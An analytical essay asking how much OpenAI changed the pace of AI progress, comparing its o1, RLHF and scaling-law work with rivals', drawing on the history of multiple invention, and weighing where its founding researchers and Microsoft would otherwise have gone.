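OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed other researchers that the approach worked. OpenAI's previous model had scored 12% on a mathematics competition, and o1 scored 74% on the same one. OpenAI also disclosed the main method, reinforcement learning on a chain of thought. A graph showed that accuracy was still rising as OpenAI spent more compute on this training, and that it also rose as the model spent more time on each answer. Anyone who had seen a modest gain from trying something similar on a small scale now knew that it was worth continuing. OpenAI also published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning, in which the model tried an approach, noticed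 that it had failed and tried another.

In its announcement, OpenAI did not explain how it graded o1's reasoning or say whether o1 searched through many possible lines of thought, though many outsiders guessed that it did. DeepSeek reported that it had tried a search method like AlphaGo's and grading each step separately, and that neither had worked well for it. Its researchers evidently did not have OpenAI's recipe and had to work out much of it themselves.

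Other laboratories may have had some hints before September 2024, since news reports about a secret reasoning project at OpenAI had been circulating since November 2023. Even work they began in early 2024 may therefore have been influenced by OpenAI. DeepSeek's GRPO, which R1 later used, seems the best candidate for independent work because it grew out of the company's existing research on mathematics.

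### Why a short lag proves little

People who think OpenAI was replaceable often point out how quickly other labs caught up. They argue that if DeepSeek could match o1 in four months, it must already have been close to building a similar model on its own.

Suppose a laboratory has ten promising research ideas, only one of which will work, and each takes four months to test. If it tries them in random order, it will take 22 months on average to finish testing the right one. If a competitor announces a success before the laboratory starts, and says roughly which idea it used, the laboratory can drop the other nine and have its own version in four months. The lag between the two results is then only four months, although the announcement brought the second one forward by 18. These numbers are invented, but the lag understates the announcement's effect in the same way whenever choosing what to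 build is harder than building it.

Nobody could assemble a strong language model, enough chips and people who knew reinforcement learning in four months, so DeepSeek must already have had them when o1 came out. It would have had them without o1 too.

| Advance | Work elsewhere before OpenAI's result | OpenAI's result | Comparable work elsewhere afterwards | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
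| Scaling laws | Baidu, December 2017; Rosenfeld and colleagues, September 2019 | January 2020 | DeepMind's corrected version, March 2022 | 26 months | Discovered independently, but the guide to spending compute was new |
| RLHF for large language models | TAMER, 2009; joint paper with DeepMind, June 2017 | InstructGPT, March 2022 | DeepMind, March 2022; Anthropic, April 2022 | Up to 1 month | Older idea, but the same small community made all the large chatbots that used it |
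| Reasoning training | STaR, March 2022; GRPO, February 2024 | o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek, November 2024; Google, December 2024; Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | 2 to 4 months | Other laboratories had the parts, but their complete systems followed o1 |

The lags in the table rank the advances in almost the reverse order of how independently they were discovered. Scaling laws have the longest lag, yet they are the clearest case of independent discovery. DeepMind took 26 months because it was correcting OpenAI's law, which was already public, so nobody needed to rediscover it. RLHF has the shortest lag because its developers had worked together.

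The scaling laws would have been known by 2020 without OpenAI, but it might have taken another year or two for somebody to spend millions of dollars on one model because of them. RLHF would probably have reached chatbots a year or two later than it did, most likely through DeepMind, and chatbots would have relied on imitation learning until then. Reasoning training looks the most replaceable of the three once strong language models exist. Google and DeepSeek were both working on closely related methods before o1, and I would be surprised if neither had developed it within about a year.

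That estimate assumes the language models would have arrived when they did, but without OpenAI they might have come later too. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were both founded in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown investors how much money a language model could make. If GPT-3 and ChatGPT had each arrived two years later, these companies might not have existed in 2024, and Google might not yet have had a model good enough to learn from its own reasoning.

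## Do technologies arrive when they are due?

Several groups found scaling laws independently, and sociologists have collected hundreds of similar cases from other fields. Many of these sociologists concluded that an invention arrives when conditions are ready for it, whoever makes it. Historians who study a single invention tend to get the opposite impression, because they keep finding decisions that could easily have gone another way. If the sociologists are right, then even before we look at its history, we should expect OpenAI to have made little difference to AI progress.

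### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. According to Allport's *Social Change* (1924), an analysis of Ogburn's theory, Ogburn reasoned that human biology changes far more slowly than culture, so better brains can't explain the growth of invention. Culture supplies inventors with materials and ideas, and once it has supplied everything an invention needs, somebody will put the parts together. Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) argues that if discoveries converge in this way, replaying history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

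The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Part of his evidence was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left much of his work unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without seeing his notes. Merton (1963) remarks that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had already pointed out repeatedly that different people make the same discovery independently.

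But Cavendish's case also shows that even if a discovery is inevitable, its date can vary by decades. He found Ohm's law, which relates voltage to electric current, in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. When Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, they found that about 20% occurred within a single year, but 34% were spread over ten years or more.

The lists also don't show how often discoveries are *not* repeated. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, argues that anecdotes prove only that multiple discovery is possible. Measuring how common it is requires a sample chosen without regard to whether the discoveries were repeated. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, tried to build one from a Wikipedia timeline, taking about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and checking whether each had more than one inventor.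 This is a fairer test, although more people were probably trying to make these famous inventions than obscure ones.

Lemley notes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that inventions that only one person or team comes up with often result from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. GPT-3 didn't come about in either way, but an expensive project that most experts think is a bad idea could also have only one team working on it, even if the necessary knowledge is public.

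### The telephone

The telephone is a favourite example of an inevitable invention. In the 1870s telegraph companies wanted to send several messages along one wire at once. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both tried giving each message its own musical pitch, and sending several tones along a wire is close to sending a voice. On 14 February 1876 Bell filed his patent application a few hours before Gray reached the patent office. Bell's company then fought Western Union, which had bought the rights to Gray's invention, and the dispute cost millions of dollars before it ended in Bell's favour in 1879, according to Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025).

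Without Bell, Gray might have put the telephone aside for years, even though the two men filed within hours of each other. Gray had filed only a notice that he was working on the idea, and he had not yet built a telephone that worked. The historian David Hounshell argued that Gray's expertise held him back. Gray knew the telegraph business well, and its leaders thought that sending more telegrams was worth a fortune and that talking along a wire was a novelty. Google's managers made a similar judgment about Meena when they doubted that a chatbot would be popular enough to justify the risk.

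### Lemons, railways and the pill

Some discoveries have gone unused for decades even though everything needed to use them was available. In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon in the British navy, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment, such as cider, vinegar or seawater. One pair got two oranges and a lemon every day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men was fit for duty and the other had nearly recovered. Lind published the result in 1753, but the navy did not generally supply its ships with lemon juice until 1795.

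Lemons were available the whole time, and the navy badly needed a cure for scurvy. But Lind put his experiment in the middle of a long book, believed the disease had several causes, and recommended a boiled-down syrup that had lost most of its vitamin C. It took a well-connected doctor, Gilbert Blane, to persuade the Admiralty. Baidu's scaling curves seem to be a similar case, since they were public for more than two years before OpenAI bet millions of dollars on a single general language model.

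In other cases an early choice fixes a design. George Stephenson laid the rails of his early English railways 4 feet 8½ inches apart, following the wagonways at the coal mines where he had worked. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose just over 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, which made his trains faster and steadier. Brunel's engines did better in trials for a royal commission in 1845. But Britain already had about 1,900 miles of Stephenson's track and fewer than 300 of Brunel's, so the commission recommended Stephenson's gauge, and the Great Western converted its last wide track in 1892. Most of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. His choice had a lasting effect on railway design but hardly any on when countries got railways. OpenAI could likewise have made the chatbot the standard form of AI without changing the date of AGI by much.

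The contraceptive pill depended heavily on one sponsor. In the early 1950s chemists at two companies, Syntex and Searle, separately made hormones that could prevent pregnancy. Neither company wanted to pay for research on contraception, which was illegal in some American states and might have provoked a boycott. Katharine McCormick, a rich widow who had trained as a biologist, began funding the work of Gregory Pincus in 1953. She eventually gave about $2 million, nearly the whole cost. American regulators approved Searle's pill as a contraceptive in 1960.

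Without McCormick, the pill would probably still have come. Both companies' hormones went on sale in 1957 as treatments for menstrual disorders, and many women wanted them as contraceptives. Sooner or later a company would have noticed the demand and decided it outweighed the risk of a boycott. Nobody knows whether that would have taken two years or ten. This case resembles OpenAI's more than the others do, because several companies had the ingredients, the established ones feared for their reputations, and an outsider with a wealthy backer went first.

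### Cheaper computing

The best-known argument that AI's advances were inevitable is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern repeat over 70 years of work on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers programmed in what people knew about the subject, which helped for a while, until a simpler method that used much more computing did better. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that tried to copy human understanding of the game. Sutton attributed this pattern to the steady fall in the cost of computing.

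If Sutton is right, something like GPT-3 was bound to succeed once chips were cheap enough. But he called the lesson bitter because researchers kept refusing to learn it. A field can spend years on the wrong method while chips get cheaper, so the date of a breakthrough depends partly on when some group changes its mind.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks computing costs leave only a limited period in which a breakthrough is likely to happen. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that key insights about training neural networks came long before they were useful, because computing was too expensive. A breakthrough can't come before the computing it needs, but it is also unlikely to come much later, because once computing is cheap enough, any PhD student can try the idea and somebody will find that it works.

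This is convincing for ideas that are cheap to test, but GPT-3 cost millions of dollars. If the training run cost $5 million in 2020 and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run would cost $50,000, still a lot for a student, in about 2037. Better methods would bring that date forward, and students could have found hints in much smaller models. Still, for most of that period only a company or a rich donor could have made the attempt, so GPT-3 could have arrived at any time over a wide range of years, and how a few organisations chose to spend their money affected when it did.

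### Competition without a timetable

Dafoe had worked out a position between the two camps in his 2015 paper "On Technological Determinism". Historians who oppose determinism often say that technology merely opens a door and people choose whether to go through. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, its rivals have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group. Over the long run, useful technologies spread whether or not most people want them.

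His main example is Japan, which had firearms when the Tokugawa shoguns came to power around 1600. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill. Other historians doubt that Japan gave up guns so completely. The policy lasted until 1853, when an American fleet arrived with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded trade. Japan spent the following decades industrialising as fast as it could.

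So competition did eventually decide the matter, but only after about two centuries. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island. Google was never so well protected from Facebook and Microsoft, so it could not have held back useful language models for long. But Dafoe's mechanism only starts once some competitor has adopted the technology and gained from it. It makes a world with no chatbots in 2050 very implausible, but gives little reason to expect the first popular one in 2023 rather than 2028.

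Dafoe also noticed that researchers' conclusions depend on how closely they look. Those who study individual decisions find that people and ideas matter, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody controls, and both can be right. He suspects that many claims about early choices locking in a technology are exaggerated, including the claim that electric cars could have won a century ago. Wiblin offered a milder version, in which early investment might have made them practical five or ten years sooner. Five years is a short time in the history of transport, but it could be most of the time people have to make AI safe before AGI arrives.

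### Can every event be decisive?

The same disagreement appeared in a 2023 exchange between Christiano and Habryka about RLHF. Habryka had guessed that ChatGPT alone did as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that one could make similar claims about OpenAI's existence, GPT-3, Google's decision not to scale up its models aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of transformers, and that the claimed effects would add up to too much. Together, he wrote, these factors explain 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%".

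Variance measures how widely outcomes are spread. It is the average of the squared distances from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. When causes are independent of one another, their variances add up to the total. Later in the exchange Christiano conceded that the sizes of their effects do not have to. If the standard deviation of investment is $100 billion, there could be 100 independent causes that each push it up or down by $10 billion. In billions of dollars,

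100 × 10² = 10,000 = 100²

The sizes of the 100 effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, because some effects push investment up, others push it down, and they mostly cancel out. Each cause explains only 1% of the variance, but without it investment would have been $10 billion higher or lower. Habryka's figure could therefore be right even if ChatGPT was just one of 100 equally important causes. By then, Habryka and Christiano had also found that they meant different totals. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5% on that.

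The corrected calculation still assumes independent causes, but OpenAI's founding, GPT-3 and ChatGPT are not independent. OpenAI made GPT-3, and ChatGPT was built on GPT-3's successor, so if we remove any one of the three from history, we lose ChatGPT and its $10 billion. Each was necessary for the same $10 billion, so we can't add their effects together and claim $30 billion. Christiano's objection works well against that kind of double counting.

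The total is also questionable because Habryka estimated it from how much investment changes from year to year. A counterfactual depends on how much investment in 2023 would differ between possible histories, and nobody has data on that.

### What makes a counterfactual credible

Political scientists have the same difficulty with wars and revolutions, which also happen only once. James Fearon (1991) and a 1996 book edited by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed standards for judging imagined histories. Three are especially useful here.

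An imagined history should change as little of the real one as possible. If it needs five separate changes to reach its conclusion, we can't tell which of them led to that conclusion.

A counterfactual should also fit what we know about causes, including the causes of the thing it removes. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel calculated how the United States would have fared without railways, and suggested that motor vehicles might have appeared sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that any theory of invention that predicts earlier motor vehicles would probably predict railways too. The same objection applies to arguments about OpenAI. If cheap chips and ambitious billionaires would have produced GPT-3 without OpenAI, they might well have produced a similar organization too.

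Finally, anyone who proposes a counterfactual should say what evidence would count for or against it. We can't observe the imagined world, but the theory behind it should also predict things in the real one. For example, someone who believes that a laboratory with no rivals releases its work slowly should expect slow releases in other industries with a single leader, and should become less confident if they don't find them.

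### A world where nobody believed in AGI

David Manheim's "The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline" is the most detailed alternative history of this kind. He imagines a world in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn about the dangers of AI, never spoke to Hassabis or Altman, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google still invents the transformer, and in 2021 cloud companies quietly begin renting out language models a little better than GPT-2, which everyone regards as clever parrots. Businesses use them to answer customers and negotiate prices. Hobbyists discover that larger models work much better, and the big companies follow. By 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on models far beyond GPT-4, with almost no research on safety, and by 2028 people are losing control of the systems that run their infrastructure.

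Manheim says that a story is not evidence. He wrote his to challenge the assumption that the world would have had more time to make AI safe without the people who worried about AGI. He thinks AI would have started later, sped up more sharply and met with less caution. Whether a late start leads to faster progress afterwards depends on how much that progress was limited by chips and how much by ideas.

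The story does poorly on the first standard. It removes an intellectual movement and three companies, then makes another change that has little to do with either. In reality, only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which limits how fast anyone can expand production. In Manheim's story, European regulators pushed ASML into licensing its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so chip production can grow quickly when the plot depends on it. Without this change, the late start might have led to a long wait for chips and a much less explosive ending.

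One reader objected that the ambition to build thinking machines did not depend on Yudkowsky. Philosophy courses already taught the Turing test, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and popular authors were predicting when machines would match people. The reader guessed that AI in 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind. Manheim replied that people who say this treat technology as predetermined, and cited solar power, which the world largely neglected for a couple of decades. He also asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals, would have concentrated on language models at all.

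By January 2020, Google had trained Meena with at least a third as much compute as GPT-3 just to get a better chatbot, a goal that doesn't require a belief in AGI. This makes Manheim's date of 2025 for models on the scale of GPT-3.5 look late. However, Meena's team knew about GPT-2, and Manheim's scenario also delays chips and data centres by years.

The detail makes the story easy to picture, which can make it seem more likely than it is. If it had ten steps and each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about an 11% chance of happening.

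A history that removes only OpenAI can change much less. DeepMind, Google Brain, the price of chips and the general belief that AGI is possible all stay as they were in 2015, and a handful of very good researchers keep their jobs or look for other ones.

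## Where would OpenAI's researchers have worked instead?

If OpenAI had never been founded, other companies would have hired its researchers, since several were already bidding for them in 2015. Many would probably have ended up at Google or DeepMind. It is harder to say whether Google would have moved faster with them, or whether they would have achieved less there than they did in a small laboratory.

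### The researchers and their other options

OpenAI named nine founding members in December 2015. Sutskever had been a research scientist at Google (Fortune, 2015), and Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Four others were doctoral students or had just finished their doctorates. The remaining three, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata, were mainly engineers.

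The table below covers the five researchers among the founders and three people who joined later and worked on GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The last column is a judgement about where each person would have gone.

| Researcher | Came from | Known competing offer | Probable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Google Brain | Google, up to $6 million a year | Google |
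| John Schulman | Berkeley, doctoral student | DeepMind, $250,000 a year | DeepMind |
| Wojciech Zaremba | New York University, doctoral student | Facebook, about $1.25 million a year (verbal) | Facebook |
| Andrej Karpathy | Stanford, after internships at Google and DeepMind | None known | Google or DeepMind |
| Diederik Kingma | University of Amsterdam, doctoral student | None known | Google, which he joined in 2018 |
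| Alec Radford | indico, a start-up he co-founded | None known | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | None known | Google |
| David Luan | Axon, which had bought his start-up | None known | Another start-up |

Two of the eight came straight from Google. Schulman, Karpathy and Kingma would probably have gone to Google or DeepMind too, which makes five of the eight. Those three are guesses and could easily be wrong. Schulman, for example, had an offer from DeepMind that he thought he could easily negotiate up to $300,000, but DeepMind was in London. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan jokes that OpenAI initially appealed to people who lived in San Francisco and didn't want to commute to Google's headquarters or move to London. Schulman might have preferred a job at Google in California, or a university post.

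Without OpenAI, these researchers would also have been scattered. Zaremba would most likely have gone to Facebook, where LeCun, one of his doctoral supervisors, ran the AI laboratory. Sutskever would have been in California and Schulman perhaps in London, so no single small office would have had both Radford's work on language models and Schulman's on reinforcement learning.

### The bidding in December 2015

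In the summer of 2015 Altman invited Musk, Sutskever, Amodei and a few others to a dinner near Stanford. They discussed whether anyone could create a laboratory from scratch with the world's best AI researchers, and Brockman recalls in *My path to OpenAI* that they concluded it was "not obviously impossible". It was still hard to do. Two of the guests, Amodei and Chris Olah, were at Google Brain when OpenAI opened that December and joined only later.

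On the morning of the announcement, 11 December, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people were cornering OpenAI's recruits at the field's main conference, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. A little over an hour before the news went out, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

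Altman was passing on a rumour, and the emails do not show what DeepMind offered. But OpenAI took the threat seriously. According to a message from Brockman in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

Google tried hardest to keep Sutskever. In court on 11 May 2026, he testified that it had offered him as much as $6 million a year to stay, The Indian Express reports. He joined OpenAI instead, which paid him about $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax return.

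Musk has called hiring Sutskever "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He testified that he recruited OpenAI's key people himself, and that Larry Page never spoke to him again after Sutskever left Google (quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*). The emails show him playing a smaller part, offering to phone anyone who was wavering and pressing for higher pay, while Altman organised the dinner and got Sutskever's final answer. Musk had a reason to claim the credit, because he was suing over a company he said would not exist without him.

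OpenAI did not always hire or keep the researchers it wanted. In February 2016 Brockman wanted to hire Ian Goodfellow, whom he considered the best researcher at Google Brain. Google was paying Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. Goodfellow joined OpenAI but went back to Google about a year later. Andrew Tulloch, who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, was "very close to saying yes" but stayed there.

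These bids are good evidence that Google would have kept Sutskever if OpenAI had not existed, but much weaker evidence that it would have followed his advice. A company can pay a researcher millions of dollars, partly to keep him from competitors, and still give most of its chips to other people.

### More chips, but more people sharing them

The case for faster progress at Google starts from Sutskever's view of research. In June 2017 he told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He said that universities could once compete with Google because a large cluster was useful mainly for running many experiments at the same time. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware to be competitive. Google had far more chips than anyone else, so if Sutskever was right,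 it was the obvious place for him and his colleagues to work.

Google would also have had two respected scientists in the same building arguing for much larger models. Shazeer was talking about models with a trillion parameters in 2017, and Sutskever kept telling people that data centres would one day cover the world. No rival laboratory would have been hiring Google's staff away.

Luan's experience suggests the opposite. He ran engineering at OpenAI while it developed GPT-2, then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models. He told Latent Space that Google Brain allocated its chips through an internal market, where researchers used credits to buy computing time at a price that depended on demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. He thinks Google should have given Shazeer half of its chips, and that if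 it had, "they would have destroyed us".

The scaling formulas that OpenAI published in 2020 can be used to estimate the benefit of pooling compute. Suppose 20 researchers have equal shares of a laboratory's chips, and 19 of them give theirs to the twentieth. By those formulas, the best use of 20 times the compute is a model about nine times larger, with a loss about 15% lower. For GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, that would mean growing to roughly 13 billion. But the laboratory also loses 19 other experiments, any of which might have produced something useful. Pooling therefore makes sense when an idea's value is apparent only at a large scale and somebody has good reason to pick that idea over the others.

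Google's record does not entirely fit Luan's account. Its researchers trained Meena with about a third of the compute that GPT-3 used, and used even more chip time just for a comparison in a translation paper. The credit market evidently did not prevent runs of that size. Luan led Google's language work only after he left OpenAI, so he saw how Google divided its chips from about the time of GPT-3, not in 2017. He was also speaking as the head of a start-up that depended on the belief that small, focused teams beat large companies.

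Google probably lacked someone with the authority to choose one large model over everything else. Luan describes this as a research leader's job, which involves moving people and chips to the projects that are working and closing some of the others. Sutskever did that sort of work as OpenAI's research director. At Google he would have been one of many senior scientists, and could have done it only if his managers had promoted him or he had convinced them.

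### Radford's first language models

Radford's early work is a useful test of the argument for concentrated effort, because the GPT series grew out of it. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, an OpenAI article of April 2017, describes a network that he and four colleagues trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network kept 4,096 numbers as a running summary of the text it had read. When the team used those numbers to sort sentences into positive and negative, they found that one of them carried almost all the information. Nobody had taught the network about sentiment, but it had learned to track whether a reviewer was pleased because this helped it predict the next character.

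The system beat the previous best on a standard test, with 91.8% accuracy against 90.2%. With only 11 labelled examples, it could match an earlier system trained on 6,920. Radford and his colleagues wrote that they were "very surprised", and suggested that training large networks to predict the next step might be a good general approach. Pearce calls the model "GPT-0" in *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*.

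Radford's model took one month to train on four GPUs. OpenAI had about 600 GPUs that summer, so he was using less than 1% of them. A year later, GPT-1 took a month to train on eight. A researcher at Google could easily have had that many, so concentrated computing power can't explain how OpenAI found the idea.

In 2017 OpenAI was concentrating on the video game Dota and robotics rather than language models. Each of its Dota experiments used more than a thousand processor cores. In his June update to Musk, Sutskever discussed Dota, robots and programs that learn by competing with each other. If he mentioned language models at all, it was only among "a few more cool smaller projects". In July he predicted that robotics should be completely solved within three years. If OpenAI had put all its resources into its favourite idea that year, it might have ended the work that led to GPT-3.

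OpenAI left some researchers free to follow their own interests, and Radford benefited, but Google Brain offered at least as much of that freedom. One of Radford's co-authors, Rafał Józefowicz, came from Google Brain, where he led a study of large language models with Shazeer and others in 2016. Somebody with Radford's interests would have found colleagues at Google Brain.

We have a rough idea of what might have happened to Radford at Google, because his close collaborator Luke Metz went there. They had worked together at indico and written a well-known paper on generating images. Metz joined Google Brain in 2016 and spent years on a different problem, training neural networks that train other networks. He may have preferred that problem, so this one comparison proves very little, but it does show that Google would hire such people and that a good researcher could spend a long time there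 without building anything like GPT.

OpenAI diverged from other labs after the first results. Pearce's *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2* describes the discovery that these models could do tasks simply by generating text as "gradual and somewhat accidental". GPT-1's researchers had tried this as a side analysis, and they made it the main subject of GPT-2. They kept the same basic design and scaled everything up. Luan remembers that he and Radford looked at the GPT-2 paper's description of the model, which was about a paragraph long, and expected senior researchers to complain that it contained nothing new. OpenAI still made its next model more than 100 times larger.

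Concentrated effort explains GPT-3 fairly well but GPT-1 poorly. Without OpenAI, Radford or somebody like him could have developed something much like GPT-1 at Google by 2018 or 2019. The delay would probably have come afterwards, when he would have had to ask for a large share of Google's chips to train a model that had little novelty and wasn't tied to a product.

### Noam Shazeer

Shazeer already had the conviction Google's managers lacked. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan worried every day that Shazeer would build such a model first, because he had the right design, the skill to scale it up and a company with more chips than anyone. Shazeer didn't, which Luan blames on how Google allocated its computing power.

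But Google had let Shazeer do a great deal of research. He had worked there since 2000, helped to invent the transformer, and was building models with hundreds of billions of parameters by 2020. NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) recounts that management stopped him only from releasing the chatbot Meena, and that he and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 to start Character.AI. His departure is therefore good evidence that a large company can withhold a working chatbot from the public, but only modest evidence that it can't do the research.

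Character.AI quickly became one of the most popular chatbot companies, so Shazeer was right about the demand. In 2024 Google effectively ended its independence by paying about $2.7 billion to license its technology and bring him back, and he became a technical lead of Gemini. By then a leading model cost far more to train than most start-ups could raise. The freedom of a small company was most useful earlier, when researchers could still get surprising results with four or eight GPUs and developing a promising one took millions of dollars rather than billions.

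In June 2026 Shazeer moved again, this time to OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with him since the company's beginning, and that it "only took 10 years". If Altman had persuaded him in 2015, Google would have lost Shazeer before he helped invent the transformer. Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, did leave Google for OpenAI and helped develop its reasoning models, according to ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Google Brain*. Without OpenAI, Kaiser might well have done that work at Google.

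### Would another start-up have filled the gap?

Three start-ups with transformer inventors among their founders provide limited evidence that OpenAI was replaceable. Shazeer co-founded Character.AI in 2021, and Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started Adept with Luan in January 2022. Both companies came after GPT-3, when investors could see what a large language model could do, so they are a poor guide to a world in which nobody had built one. Cohere is slightly better evidence because Aidan Gomez and two partners founded it in 2019, before GPT-3, though in the same year as GPT-2.

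Their later histories do not suggest that any of them would have taken OpenAI's place. Adept raised more than $400 million but focused on software that operates a computer for office workers, because Luan expected large companies to turn general language models into a cheap commodity. He later ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, according to the podcast Unsupervised Learning.

Start-ups from before 2015 are more informative, since OpenAI could not have inspired them. One was DeepMind, and another was Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010 to build human-like AI. Musk and Zuckerberg both invested in Vicarious, so rich people would pay for ambitious AI research without OpenAI's example. But Vicarious modelled its designs on the brain, moved into robotics, and sold itself to Google's parent company in 2022. Google had also bought the tiny company that Sutskever formed with Geoffrey Hinton,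 which is how he came to work there in 2013.

Brockman would probably have started an AI company. He had left Stripe in 2015, and that June he told Altman that he planned to found one within a year. It might have attracted some of the same engineers. It is less clear that Sutskever would have joined, because OpenAI won him over partly with its mission, and an ordinary start-up would have had to compete with Google's $6 million offer by promising future profits. Google could also have bought an ordinary start-up from its investors, as it had bought DeepMind. It could not buy OpenAI that way, because OpenAI began as a non-profit with no shares, though it could still try to hire the staff.

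Google's lead would have discouraged others as well. Altman testified in May 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI because he thought Google was so far ahead (Gold and Delouya 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He was defending the company in court and had some reason to make its beginnings sound daring, but Musk's gloomy emails from 2018 support his account.

A new laboratory would also have needed to choose language models and spend heavily on making them larger. According to Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis*, the idea that networks would keep getting more intelligent as they grew was still very unpopular when GPT-3's results were attracting public attention. OpenAI itself began with games and robots and took more than three years to commit to language.

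Another well-funded AI start-up would therefore probably have existed by 2018, but it is unlikely that any would have trained something like GPT-3 by 2020. A later start-up would most likely have come from Google. Shazeer and De Freitas wanted the public to use their chatbot, and Google refused for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, so they might still have quit in 2021 or 2022. They could not have pointed to GPT-3 when raising money, but they could have let investors try a chatbot they had built.

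## What would Microsoft have done without OpenAI?

Any start-up that wanted to train very large models needed a rich backer, and in 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have had the money, the data centres and a long rivalry with Google. Two lawsuits have made public many private emails from Microsoft executives, so we have a fairly good idea of what they were thinking.

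### Kevin Scott's email

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google, according to *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024). Most of the exchange's four pages are still redacted.

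Scott admitted he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to build the most impressive game-playing program. He took them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he then looked into the gap between Microsoft and Google in training models, he "got very, very worried".

Scott's main example was Google's BERT. Microsoft had the published design, but it needed about six months to train the larger version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had trained it in four days. Scott estimated that Google had a year to put BERT into products and start on bigger models while Microsoft was catching up. Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good".

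Scott thought Microsoft had very smart people working on search, vision and speech. But the deep learning teams among them were very small, their ambitions had been constrained, and even with more resources they would need time to learn to work at a larger scale. He put Microsoft "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". That evening Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained why he wanted to go ahead.

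The email is good evidence that Microsoft had a motive independent of OpenAI. Google's BERT model had frightened Scott, and Google was already using it to improve products that competed with Microsoft's. Without OpenAI, BERT might have looked a little different, but Microsoft would probably still have become alarmed by 2019 or 2020.

Scott was much less confident about Microsoft's ability to respond. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained within a year of the email, had more than 500 times as many parameters as the model that had taken Microsoft six months to train. But Scott was arguing for an investment, so he had a reason to make Microsoft's position sound bleak.

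### How Microsoft came to invest

Microsoft was not always keen on OpenAI. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support his case, so they give only part of the story. They show that hours after OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, Nadella asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" Amazon's cloud business was among the donors, but Microsoft was not. In 2016 Microsoft won OpenAI over from Amazon by donating $50 million of computing over three years.

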